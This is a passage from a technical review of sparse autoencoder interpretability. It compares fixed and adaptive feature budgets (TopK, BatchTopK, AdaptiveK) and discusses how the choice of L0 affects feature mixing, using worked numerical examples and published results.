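bits. For a local explanation that covers a ball of radius $r$, Rao gives a bound on the order of $\log(Lr/\varepsilon)$, which doesn't grow exponentially with the dimension.

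The argument for the local bound is sound when the ball is small. If $r$ is at most $\varepsilon/L$, the output can't move by more than $\varepsilon$ inside the ball, so a single number describes it to within $\varepsilon$. Rao divides a larger ball into about $(Lr/\varepsilon)^d$ regions and gives each region its own number, but leaves out the bits needed to store these numbers. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius $2\varepsilon/L$ already needs about a thousand numbers. So the proof doesn't establish the logarithmic bound for any radius above $\varepsilon/L$.

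In the small ball, the whole explanation might be "the output is about 0.7", which is short and accurate but doesn't mention any feature or step of the computation. Rao's theorem is about matching outputs, and a mechanistic explanation has to do more than that. Looking at how features add up in an activation is a more useful way to find out how many features each input should get.

### One threshold for all inputs

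Suppose the features in an SAE's dictionary point at right angles to one another, and each direction $d_i$ has length 1. An activation is then

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. If an explanation keeps only the features in a set $S$, the reconstruction error is the sum of the squared strengths of the others:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_{i\notin S} a_i^2.$$

Call $c_i = a_i^2$ the contribution of feature $i$. To minimize the total error over many inputs with a limited average number of features, charge a price $\tau$ for each feature kept and minimize

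$$\sum_{\text{inputs}}\Big(\sum_{i\notin S} c_i + \tau\,|S|\Big).$$

Each feature on each input adds $c_i$ to this sum if the explanation omits it and $\tau$ if the explanation keeps it. The sum is therefore smallest when the explanation keeps exactly those features with $c_i > \tau$. A higher $\tau$ means fewer features, so the researcher adjusts $\tau$ until the average matches the budget. If several contributions equal $\tau$, any of them can fill the remaining slots.

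The threshold is the same for every input because each slot uses the same amount of the budget on any input. If one input kept a feature with a contribution of 0.5 while another omitted a feature with a contribution of 2, moving the slot would reduce the total error by 1.5. BatchTopK approximates this rule.

Take two inputs whose contributions both add up to 10:

- the simple input has contributions of 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2;
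- the complex input has contributions of 3, 3, 2 and 2.

With four slots in total, the two kinds of budget do as follows:

| | Kept, simple | Kept, complex | Error, simple | Error, complex | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $k = 2$ | 9, 0.5 | 3, 3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared slots | 9 | 3, 3, 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Sharing the slots cuts the total error by a third. The complex input gets more features because its contributions are spread more evenly, although their total isn't larger.

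A fixed $k$ gives the lowest total error only if the threshold leaves $k$ features on every input. This means the $k$-th largest contribution on each input must be at least as large as the $(k+1)$-th largest on every other input. The pictures of a single coloured shape from the first section meet this condition, because each contains exactly one colour and one shape, so two features is the right number for every picture. A comma and the last word of a difficult question probably don't meet this condition.

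Inputs can also differ in complexity without any gain from sharing a budget across them. In the toy model of Mencattini and colleagues, every concept has the same strength, so each feature that stands for a concept in the input removes one unit of error. Suppose one input contains two concepts and another eight. With five features to divide between them, the total error is five whether the first input gets one and the second four, or the first gets two and the second three. A fixed budget does worse only when it gives an input more features than the input has concepts, as $k = 5$ would for the first input. Apart from avoiding this waste, an adaptive budget helps when one more feature reduces the error more on some inputs than on others.

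### An input that gets no features

If we add a faint input with three contributions of 0.4, and two more slots for a total of six, the six largest contributions are 9, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0.5. The new slots go to the fourth feature of the complex input and the second feature of the simple one, so the faint input gets none.

That minimizes the total error, but it leaves the explanation of the faint input empty. If the faint input had twenty contributions of 0.4 instead of three, it would contain five times as many features as either of the other inputs and still get none of the six slots. The threshold rule therefore gives more features to inputs with more large contributions, not necessarily to inputs that contain more features. A rare behaviour may depend on small contributions.

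A researcher could divide each input's contributions by their total, so that losing a third of a faint input's total counts as much as losing a third of a strong input's. The faint input's features would count for 0.33 each, the simple input's largest feature for 0.9, and the complex input's features for 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The faint input now gets three slots, the complex input gets two and the simple input gets one.

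Minimizing the largest error on any input leads to yet another division:

| Rule for six slots | Features (simple, complex, faint) | Errors | Total error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $k = 2$ | 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 4.0, 0.4 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Smallest total error | 2, 4, 0 | 0.5, 0, 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Smallest total relative error | 1, 2, 3 | 1.0, 4.0, 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Smallest largest error | 1, 4, 1 | 1.0, 0, 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

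The faint input gets no features, one feature or three, depending on which error the researcher wants to minimize. Each of the three adaptive rules beats the fixed budget on the error it minimizes. But the rule for relative error has a slightly higher total squared error than the fixed budget, so an adaptive budget can do worse on a different measure. Including the faint input adds little error in this example, since minimizing the largest error raises the total only from 1.7 to 1.8.

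### Average error or worst-case error?

Rao defines the two kinds of error as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[d(f(x),g(x))] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_x\, d(f(x),g(x)),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of inputs. The average can never exceed the worst case. A guarantee about the worst case therefore covers the average too, but a good average says little about any particular input.

Suppose each input's error must be at most 2. In the original example with two inputs, the simple input needs one feature, which leaves an error of 1.0, and the complex one needs three, which leaves an error of 2.0. An adaptive budget uses four slots. A fixed budget has to give three to both, or six altogether, because the hardest input determines $k$. More generally, if $k_j$ is the number of features that input $j$ needs, then $m$ inputs require

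$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} k_j \ \text{ slots with an adaptive budget, and } \ m\cdot\max_j k_j \ \text{ with a fixed one.}$$

The adaptive total can't be larger, and the difference can be enormous if a few inputs are much harder than the rest.

Whether the limit on length is an average or a maximum matters at least as much. If a reader can take in at most $k$ features at a time, using fewer on a simple input doesn't allow more on a complex one. The lowest error then comes from giving every input $k$ features, which is a fixed budget.

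| | Limit on the average number of features | Limit on the features of each input |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal: low average error** | One threshold for all inputs | $k$ features for every input |
| **Goal: low worst-case error** | More features for the inputs with the largest errors | $k$ features for the hardest inputs, and fewer are enough for others |

The argument for an adaptive budget depends on being able to use fewer features on one input in exchange for more on another. That makes sense for storage or bandwidth, and it fits the usual way of comparing SAEs, which averages both L0 and error over a dataset. It makes less sense for a person who has to read each explanation separately.

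### The cost of announcing the length

With an adaptive budget, the sender has to announce how many features are coming, which took few bits in the GPT-2 example. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) describes an SAE that chooses between 20 and 320 features for each text from a dictionary of 16,384. There are 301 possible numbers, so announcing one takes $\log_2 301 \approx 8.2$ bits. Naming a feature takes 14 bits, and giving its strength takes another 7 at the precision that Ayonrinde and colleagues use, for a total of 21. The adaptive budget therefore offsets the bits spent on the announcement if it saves an average of 0.4 features per text.

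Even the example with two inputs passes this test. An adaptive budget keeps each error within 2 using four features in total instead of six, which saves 42 bits, while the two announcements take about 16. For a text with 80 features, the announcement adds only half a percent to a list of 1,680 bits. The extra bits are therefore a weak argument for a fixed budget, though a reader may still prefer explanations of a predictable length.

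### When features overlap

The derivation of the threshold assumed that features are at right angles to each other. This cannot hold for a whole dictionary, because a 768-dimensional space has room for at most 768 such directions, while SAE dictionaries for it may hold tens of thousands. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) makes a similar assumption so that an SAE's loss on an input becomes a sum over the active features. The paper acknowledges that real features violate this assumption but adopts it for convenience.

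When features overlap, a feature's strength no longer measures how much it reduces the error, and a fixed budget can do better than a common threshold. Suppose one activation has length 3, and the dictionary contains two identical features that point in exactly its direction, each with strength 3. Another activation has length 1 and a single matching feature with strength 1. A fixed budget of one feature each reconstructs both activations perfectly. A common threshold that keeps one feature per activation on average keeps both copies for the first activation and nothing for the second. The first reconstruction then has length 6 instead of 3, for a squared error of 9, and the second has a squared error of 1.

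Training discourages exact duplicates, but partial overlap can cause a milder version of the same problem. A general comparison appears in a proof by Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, whose main subject is a new encoder with a trainable activation function. They take an SAE with a given encoder and decoder and compare TopK with a common threshold that keeps $k$ features on average. If $N$ is the number of features above the threshold on an input, then

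$$|\text{error}_{\text{TopK}} - \text{error}_{\text{threshold}}| \le C\,h\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(N)}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $h$ reflects how much the benefit of adding one more feature varies. If the threshold leaves exactly $k$ features on every input, the variance is zero and the two methods have the same error. Otherwise, the result limits how far their errors can differ but doesn't show which is lower. It doesn't require features to be at right angles, so it also covers cases like the one with the duplicates.

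Yin and colleagues also assume that the variance of $N$ grows no faster than $k$. If the variance equalled $k$, the standard deviation would be 8 features at $k = 64$ (12.5% of the budget) and 20 at $k = 400$ (5%). Under assumptions like these, as the budget grows, the choice between a fixed and an adaptive budget matters less relative to the budget's size. However, a dataset that mixes trivial and difficult tokens could have a much larger variance.

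The threshold rule also takes the dictionary as given. Suppose two concepts at right angles each contribute 1 to an activation. A single feature that points halfway between them contributes 2. With a threshold of 1.5, the rule keeps the merged feature but would drop separate features for the two concepts. The threshold can therefore favour the bundling of concepts that Mencattini and colleagues describe, as can a fixed budget.

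### Large contributions and important ones

A feature can account for much of an activation but have little influence on what the model does next. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) distinguishes the network's own rate-distortion problem, where distortion means worse performance on the task, from the SAE's, where it means reconstruction error. The two problems may not rank features in the same order.

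In the simple input above, the largest contribution was 9 and the smallest 0.2, so the two features have strengths of 3 and about 0.45. Suppose the rest of the model multiplies the strong feature by 0.1 and the weak one by 2, and adds the results to an output. Then the strong feature changes the output by 0.3 and the weak one by 0.9. A threshold on contributions keeps the strong feature and drops the weak one, even though the weak one has three times the effect.

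Engineers who design communication systems have a similar problem. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that send only what the receiver needs for its task, instead of reproducing the whole signal as closely as possible. It describes a drone-control study in which filtering out redundant commands reduced data transmission by over 60% while control remained effective. The engineers could tell which commands were redundant because they knew what the drone was supposed to do. Someone explaining a language model first has to choose which of its outputs the explanation should account for.

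Once researchers have chosen the outputs, they can measure the error on them, as Ayonrinde and colleagues allow. Gauderis and colleagues suggest measuring the distance on data from interventions if the explanation is supposed to be causally faithful. If each feature affected a separate output, the derivation of the threshold would still work, with squared effects in place of contributions.

Several features usually affect the same output, and their effects can cancel. Suppose one feature raises an output by 0.9 and another lowers it by 0.9. Dropping either one changes the output by 0.9, but dropping both leaves it unchanged. An explanation that minimizes the number of features at a given output error would therefore drop both, even though the model used them. To rule this out, the error has to include what happens when an intervention changes only one of the features.

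## What goes wrong when too few or too many features are active?

The threshold rule divides slots among features that an SAE has already learned. But the number of features active during training also affects which features the SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the average number of active features, or L0, has a correct value, and that an SAE trained at any other value learns features that each mix several concepts. If so, training an SAE with L0 below that value would shorten the explanation, but its parts would no longer match the concepts in the model.

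### Five features, two at a time

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso begin with artificial data. Each activation is a sum of up to five features, which point at right angles to one another. Each feature occurs in 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average, a number the researchers call the true L0. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

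An SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learns all five features exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then train one at 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK sets the average number of active features across a batch of inputs. They start this SAE from the correct features, so any change must come from training. By the end, features 1 to 4 each contain some of feature 0 but none of one another. If the correlation is −0.4, they contain a negative amount of feature 0, and if it is zero, the features don't mix. Below an L0 of about 1.7, the learned features hardly resemble the true ones.

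Negative correlations are very common in language. An SAE's feature for French poetry might therefore include a negative component for Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together. A researcher who labelled the feature from its strongest examples would probably call it "French poetry" and miss the Harry Potter component. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures also explain some of the disappointing results from steering models by strengthening a single SAE feature, but they don't test this.

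### Why training rewards mixing

Suppose there are only two concepts, A and B, and the SAE may use only one feature per input. The concepts' directions are at right angles, and each concept has strength 1 when it occurs. A occurs alone in 40% of inputs, A and B occur together in another 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. The first two rows below come from an example in *Sparse but Wrong*, and the third adds a dictionary with a feature for A and B together. All directions have length 1.

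| Dictionary | Error, A alone | Error, A and B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A mixed with B (60:40), and B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| A, and an equal mix of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary has the largest error. A combined feature isn't absurd here, because B never occurs alone, but the incentive to mix features would exist even if B sometimes did.

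If we tilt the feature for A in the correct dictionary towards B by a tenth, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 when both concepts are present but only A gets a slot, because the tilted feature supplies some of the missing B. When A occurs without B, the error rises from 0 to 0.01. The tilt therefore lowers the average error if the first situation is more than about a twentieth as common as the second, and a smaller tilt lowers it even when the first situation is rarer than that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for any number of features and slots. This means the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

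The proof doesn't quite fit the experiments. It implies that A takes on a *positive* amount of B whenever the two compete for a slot, even if they are negatively correlated, but the experiments found negative amounts in that case. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that a negative correlation reverses the direction of the tilt, but in their formula the direction depends on the product of two positive strengths. A more likely explanation is that the proof leaves out the SAE's offset. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature, leaving other features to supply only the correlated part.

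### Fifty features, eleven at a time

The larger toy model has 50 features with random correlations. The most common occurs in about a third of inputs and the rarest in 5%, and the true L0 is 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at three values:

- At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly.
- At 5, every feature was a mixture, and the most common ones were worst affected.
- At 18, there were mixtures too, but many features were still correct.

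They also set the correct dictionary's L0 to 5. Its error was 4.88, because it had to leave out about six of the eleven features in an average input. The mixed dictionary's error was only 2.73.

The same problem can occur when the budget is closer to the true L0. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier forum post on the same idea, uses 20 features with a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, the trained SAE had an error of 0.42, lower than the correct SAE's 0.53.

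When L0 is too high, an SAE has spare slots and can often reconstruct an activation perfectly in several ways, so minimizing reconstruction error doesn't favor the correct one. For example, if an input contains only A, an SAE with two slots could use one feature for A plus a little B and another for A minus a little B, and the two amounts of B would cancel. In the forum post's toy model, the features were slightly wrong at an L0 of 6 and mostly wrong at 8. Rare features were affected most when L0 was too high, and common features when it was too low.

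### Sparsity–reconstruction plots

Papers that introduce a new kind of SAE usually plot its reconstruction error against L0 alongside the curves of older SAEs, and treat the lowest curve as the best. *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a forum post accompanying *Sparse but Wrong*, identifies two assumptions behind this practice. The first is that lower error at the same L0 means a better SAE. The second is that any reasonably small L0 is as valid as any other, so the choice depends only on how much error a researcher will accept.

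In the 50-feature model, the correct dictionary has a higher error than the trained one at every L0 below 11. This holds even at an L0 of 1, where the trained features bear almost no relation to the true ones. A training method that always found the true features would therefore look worse on a plot of error against L0 over this range.

The criticism is strongest below the true L0, since at the true L0 of 11 the trained dictionary matches the correct one. But error can be a poor guide even when L0 isn't far too low. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from a larger set of 16,384 known features, some of which can occur only if a more general one does, as "dog" implies "animal". It compares five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with a true L0 of 34. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select features one after another, had the lowest error but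 matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation using only the first part of their dictionary, matched the true features best despite a high error.

This is also a problem for the description-length criterion, which compares SAEs at equal error. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary needs fewer active features than the correct one to reach any given error, so choosing the shortest description at a fixed error may well favour the mixed dictionary.

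### Is the correct average enough?

In *SynthSAEBench*, no SAE recovered the features perfectly at any L0. The best SAE detected when true features were present with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained with the correct answers. F1 combines the share of occurrences a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right. Raising L0 made the SAEs find more occurrences but also produced more false detections.

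One reason is that these SAEs had only 4,096 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model does. *Sparse but Wrong* includes a smaller test of the same problem, with a 25-feature SAE for the 50-feature model. The best L0 was near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active in an input, instead of 11. Even at that L0, the SAE mixed some of the features it had no room for into the ones it had. So the correct L0 depends on the size of the dictionary, and a small dictionary causes mixing even when L0 is correct.

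*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui et al., 2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that SAEs generally can't fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. It proposes weighting the error differently during training.

Mencattini and colleagues independently confirm the basic mechanism. In one of their toy examples, an SAE with three features for four concepts starts with nearly one concept per feature, and training rotates the features into mixtures of concepts. They see the mixing as part of a trade-off, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see it as a mistake that the right L0 can prevent. The two views are compatible if the dictionary is large enough, but some mixing seems unavoidable if it is too small.

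### Starting too high is safer than starting too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested changing L0 during training. They trained two SAEs on the 50-feature model, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. They gradually moved both to 11 over 25,000 steps and kept them there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones.

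The difference probably arises because reducing the error pushes features into mixtures when L0 is too low, but there is no comparable push towards any particular wrong answer when L0 is too high. The mixtures may be a local minimum that the features can't leave even after L0 is corrected. A researcher who doesn't know the true L0 should therefore start with a high value and lower it.

They tried to automate this with a procedure that adjusts L0 during training. It worked very well in toy models, but in real language models it needed so much tuning that it was of limited use. The earlier forum post tried adding two errors, one calculated with a low L0 and one with a high L0. With enough weight on the high-L0 error, the SAE recovered all 20 features, at least in the toy model.

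### A measure that doesn't need the true features

To look for the correct L0 in a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the directions in the SAE's decoder. If many features contain some of the same common concept, they point partly in the same direction. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of features:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{D}{2}}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

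The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The absolute value matters because some features contain negative amounts of the shared concept. If features $i$ and $j$ contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of it, and are otherwise at right angles, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. For example, amounts of 0.3 and −0.3 give a cosine of −0.09, so the pair adds 0.09 to the sum.

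In the 50-feature model, the average similarity between the dictionary's directions was lowest at the true L0. This average can't be zero for a real SAE, because its dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions. The researcher therefore trains SAEs at many values of L0 and looks for the minimum. A researcher using this measure could also mistake related concepts for mixtures. Two breeds of dog may have similar directions in the model itself, and a correct dictionary would reproduce that similarity.

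### Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on two small language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. As a second test, they used over 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier tries to detect a known property of a text from only a few SAE features. A few features should be enough to detect the property if each one stands for a single concept.

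On layer 7 of Llama, the decoder similarity had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0 but nearly flat over a long range of higher L0. In both models, it rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200, and probing scores peaked near that L0 too. For layer 12 of Gemma, the estimated correct L0 is between 200 and 250.

Most of the public SAEs checked on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, have an L0 below 100. Each active feature takes 22 bits to describe, 7 for its strength and 15 for its name. If the right L0 for a dictionary of this size is 200, explaining a single token takes 4,400 bits, compared with less than 2,200 at an L0 below 100.

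The best L0 is hard to determine exactly. Because of the flat stretch in Gemma, the similarity measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. Probing is a useful independent check, but its scores on layer 12 range only from about 0.78 to 0.84. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that a version of this probing test was the most reliable of the SAE benchmarks he audited, with very little random variation when he repeated it on the same SAE. But when he trained four similar SAEs with three random seeds each, a different SAE scored highest for each seed on the version with 16 probing features. So the low scores at very small L0 are probably real, but the difference between an L0 of 200 and one of 250 may not be.

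"True L0" also assumes that each concept is a single direction. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to have circular representations in language models, and it isn't obvious how many features such a representation should count as.

### Too high and too low at once

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of both problems at an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma. They measured how strongly each feature's direction lined up with ordinary activations. Most features lined up less strongly than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a second group lined up much more strongly. They suspect that 750 was too high for some features and still too low for others.

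This could happen because BatchTopK uses one threshold for all features. Suppose feature A has a score of 2 when its concept is present and up to 1 when it is absent. Feature B has a score of 0.8 when its concept is present and up to 0.3 when it is absent. A threshold of 1.5 works for A, but B is never active. A threshold of 0.5 works for B, but A is active on many inputs that don't contain its concept. No single threshold works for both features, so no average L0 works for both either.

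JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. On the same layer, they did much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high. In the 50-feature model, their L0 stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties, although training didn't use that value. This fits the explanation, but the two kinds of SAE are also trained differently, so the separate thresholds may not be the only cause.

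### Evidence from other groups

No other group seems to have repeated the full comparison on Gemma and Llama, but several have tested related claims. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that single features tend to account for a larger share of the total activation at lower L0. The features with the largest shares were less interpretable and more redundant than others, which fits with common features being the worst affected at low L0. However, part of the first finding is arithmetic, because the average share is 5% with 20 active features and 0.5% with 200.

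Having too few active features also causes problems on images, but the best numbers are far below 200. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) reports that with five active features per image, information about one attribute was spread over several correlated features, and that 20 worked better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAE features with human labels, using image representations from CLIP and a dictionary of 1,024 features. The match was generally best with 16 to 32 active features and got worse with more. The figure of 200 is therefore specific to certain layers of certain models.

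The strongest evidence against simply raising the budget comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether a feature that was active on a text stayed active when the text was paraphrased. The table shows their results for rare features, and how often the last feature selected and the first one rejected had nearly equal scores:

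| $k$ | Rare features still active after a paraphrase | Activations with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Reconstruction error fell over the same range, and dictionary size made little difference. When many features are nearly tied, a small change in wording can push one out of the selection. But a larger $k$ also admits weaker activations, which would be less stable even if the features were just as good. The result shows that a list of 128 features is less reproducible than a list of 32, which matters to a reader, but not that 32 is closer to GPT-2's true L0.

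### The correct average isn't a number for each input

*Sparse but Wrong* studies the average number of active features, and its SAEs let the number vary between inputs. The true L0 of 2 in the five-feature model is also an average. If the five features occurred independently, only 35% of inputs would contain exactly two, and 32% would contain more.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK, which gives every input the same number of active features, but they expect their results to apply to it because it is so similar to BatchTopK. But their proof suggests an important difference: when the number is fixed for each input, the incentive to mix features exists whenever *any* input contains more than $k$ of them, whatever the average is. Suppose A occurs alone in 10% of inputs, A and B occur together in another 10%, and the rest contain neither. The true L0 is 0.3, but with $k = 1$, only one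 of the two can be active when they occur together, so tilting A's direction towards B's still reduces the error.

To remove the incentive completely, $k$ would have to be as large as the number of features in the input that has the most. Most inputs would then have fewer features than $k$ allows, which can also lead to the wrong features, this time because $k$ is too large.

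## Do methods that vary the number of features by input do better?

If no single $k$ suits every input, an SAE can let the number of active features vary. Some SAEs fix the total for a batch, so some inputs can have more active features than others. Others estimate how many features each input needs and select that many. Fixing the total for a batch gives a small and fairly consistent improvement over using the same $k$ for every input. The evidence that estimating the number helps is weaker.

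### Competing for a shared pool

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats selection as a problem of allocating scarce slots. A "match" is one feature active on one token, and the SAE may make at most $M$ matches in a batch. Ayonrinde compares three rules for choosing them:

- Token Choice, another name for TopK, gives each token its $k$ highest-scoring features.
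- Mutual Choice keeps the $M$ highest scores in the whole batch.
- Feature Choice gives each feature a quota of tokens, and keeps the feature's highest scores up to that quota.

Suppose a batch contains two tokens, the dictionary has four features, and there are four slots. The encoder computes these scores:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
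| "enzyme" | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

TopK with $k = 2$ keeps features 1 and 2 for both tokens. Mutual Choice keeps the scores 5, 4, 3 and 2.5, so the comma gets one feature and "enzyme" gets three. Feature Choice with a quota of one token per feature also gives the comma one feature and "enzyme" three, but not the same three. Feature 1 goes to the comma, so "enzyme" loses its score of 4, the second highest in the table, and gets feature 4 instead, with a score of only 0.8.

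Feature Choice is designed to prevent "dead" features, which are never active over millions of tokens and waste space in the dictionary. Because each feature has a quota, every feature is active in every batch. Ayonrinde reports no dead features in dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million features, compared with 7% for a TopK SAE with 16 million.

Equal quotas don't work well because some features are needed far more often than others. Ayonrinde therefore makes the quota of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $1/(i + \beta)^{\alpha}$. For GPT-2, $\alpha$ is about 1 and $\beta$ is about 6.8, so the most common feature gets roughly 14 times the quota of the hundredth. This recovered over 10% more of the model's performance than equal quotas did.

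BatchTopK, which other researchers developed at about the same time, is nearly the same as Mutual Choice, and both approximate the common-threshold rule. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature its own threshold instead of selecting the highest scores from a pool, and a penalty during training controls how many features pass on average. TopK, BatchTopK and Mutual Choice all assume that a higher score means a more important feature. JumpReLU assumes this only when comparing scores for the same feature, so it can accommodate features whose scores have different natural scales.

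### The start-of-text token

Ayonrinde trained these SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small and counted the active features on each token. The counts form two peaks, an upper one that includes most tokens and a lower one that comes from the special token marking the start of a text.

This token is an unusually good test case because its activation is always the same. A dictionary could store that activation as a single feature, and the explanation would be complete. The SAE uses fewer features for this token, the simplest possible input, than for other inputs, but it still uses about 10. Ayonrinde suggests using this token to test future methods.

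Using fewer features on the start-of-text token can't improve the average much either. Suppose the budget averages 50 features per token and each 64-token context begins with one start-of-text token. Cutting that token to 10 features frees 40, which is less than one extra feature for each of the other 63 tokens. Most of any benefit must therefore come from differences among ordinary tokens.

Ayonrinde also scales every activation to length 1 before encoding, so weak activations are not at a disadvantage to strong ones when slots are divided, much as under the rule for relative error. The division of slots therefore depends on both this preprocessing and the selection rule.

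### How large is the gain?

Ayonrinde finds that Mutual Choice and Feature Choice preserve GPT-2's performance better than TopK at the same average number of features. But the Mutual Choice SAEs had an extra training term that revives underused features, and training of the Feature Choice SAEs started from the Mutual Choice SAEs. Some of the improvement may come from fuller use of the dictionary, as Ayonrinde acknowledges, rather than from varying the number of features.

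A cleaner comparison is available because Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, trained both TopK and BatchTopK as baselines for a method of their own. These are their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features:

| Target $k$ | TopK: active features | TopK: variance explained | BatchTopK: active features | BatchTopK: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.828 | 19.5 | 0.831 |
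| 40 | 40 | 0.857 | 38.3 | 0.857 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.882 | 75.6 | 0.882 |
| 160 | 160 | 0.904 | 150.6 | 0.904 |
| 320 | 320 | 0.927 | 302.3 | 0.928 |

At targets of 40 features or more, BatchTopK explains the same amount of variance with 4 to 6% fewer features. At a target of 80, with the 21 bits per feature that a dictionary of this size requires, this saves about 90 of 1,680 bits. The saving is small, but more than enough to cover the bits needed to encode how many features each input uses.

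On image activations from CLIP, most of BatchTopK's apparent advantage over TopK comes from using more features. With a target of 140 features, BatchTopK explains 0.943 of the variance and TopK explains 0.933, but BatchTopK overshot the target and used 153. Interpolating between TopK's results at 140 and 180, we estimate that TopK would explain about 0.940 with 153 features.

### Rating the difficulty of a text

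AdaptiveK, the SAE from Yao and colleagues, decides how many features to use before it selects any. Its procedure is:

1. Ask a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to rate the complexity of a 1,024-token text from 0 to 10.
2. Train a linear probe to predict that rating from the activation of the text's last token. (A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers.)
3. Convert the predicted rating $c$ into a number of features.
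4. Keep that many of the highest-scoring features, as in TopK.

The conversion uses an S-shaped curve:

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(c/10 - 0.5)}}$$

Yao and colleagues set $k_{\min} = 20$, $k_{\max} = 320$ and $s = 6$. A rating of 0 gives 34 features, 5 gives 170 and 10 gives 306, because the curve never quite reaches its limits. The paper's text mentions an input with 394 features, which is more than the formula allows. The chart it refers to has a maximum of 294, so 394 is probably a misprint.

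The rating in the first step covers six qualities. The density of concepts has the largest weight, at 25%. Vocabulary and sentence structure have 20% each, and specialized knowledge, logical structure and reliance on outside context share the remaining 35%. GPT-4.1-mini's instructions also include sentence length and the proportion of passive sentences. Most of these qualities make a text hard for a person to read, but it isn't obvious that they also determine how many features a model has active on the text's last token.

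The probe predicts the ratings fairly well. On Pythia-70M, the correlation is 0.72, so the probe accounts for about half of the variance in the ratings. More flexible predictors do hardly any better, so Yao and colleagues conclude that language models represent complexity along roughly a single direction.

The number of features rises steadily with the complexity of the text. On Gemma-2-2B, texts rated 0 to 2 get 112 features on average, and texts rated 8 to 10 get 275. This isn't evidence that complex texts need more features, because the formula assigns more features to texts with higher predicted ratings, so the number has to rise if the probe works at all.

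The figures also show the probe's errors. With a perfect probe, a text rated 2 would get 63 features and a text rated 0 would get 34. The average of 112 is higher because the probe rates extreme texts as closer to the middle than they are. AdaptiveK therefore gives the simplest texts about twice as many features as its formula would assign with accurate ratings, even though an adaptive budget should save the most features on these texts.

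### Would random budgets do as well?

Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK reconstructs activations better than all seven of their baselines at the same average number of features. They class one baseline, BatchTopK, with the methods that use a fixed number, but it fixes only the average, and the number varies by input. Letting the number vary therefore probably doesn't explain AdaptiveK's advantage by itself.

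Researchers could test whether the ratings matter by assigning the same collection of $k$ values to texts at random and retraining the SAE. If the error stayed the same, complexity couldn't be the reason for AdaptiveK's success. Yao and colleagues don't report this experiment.

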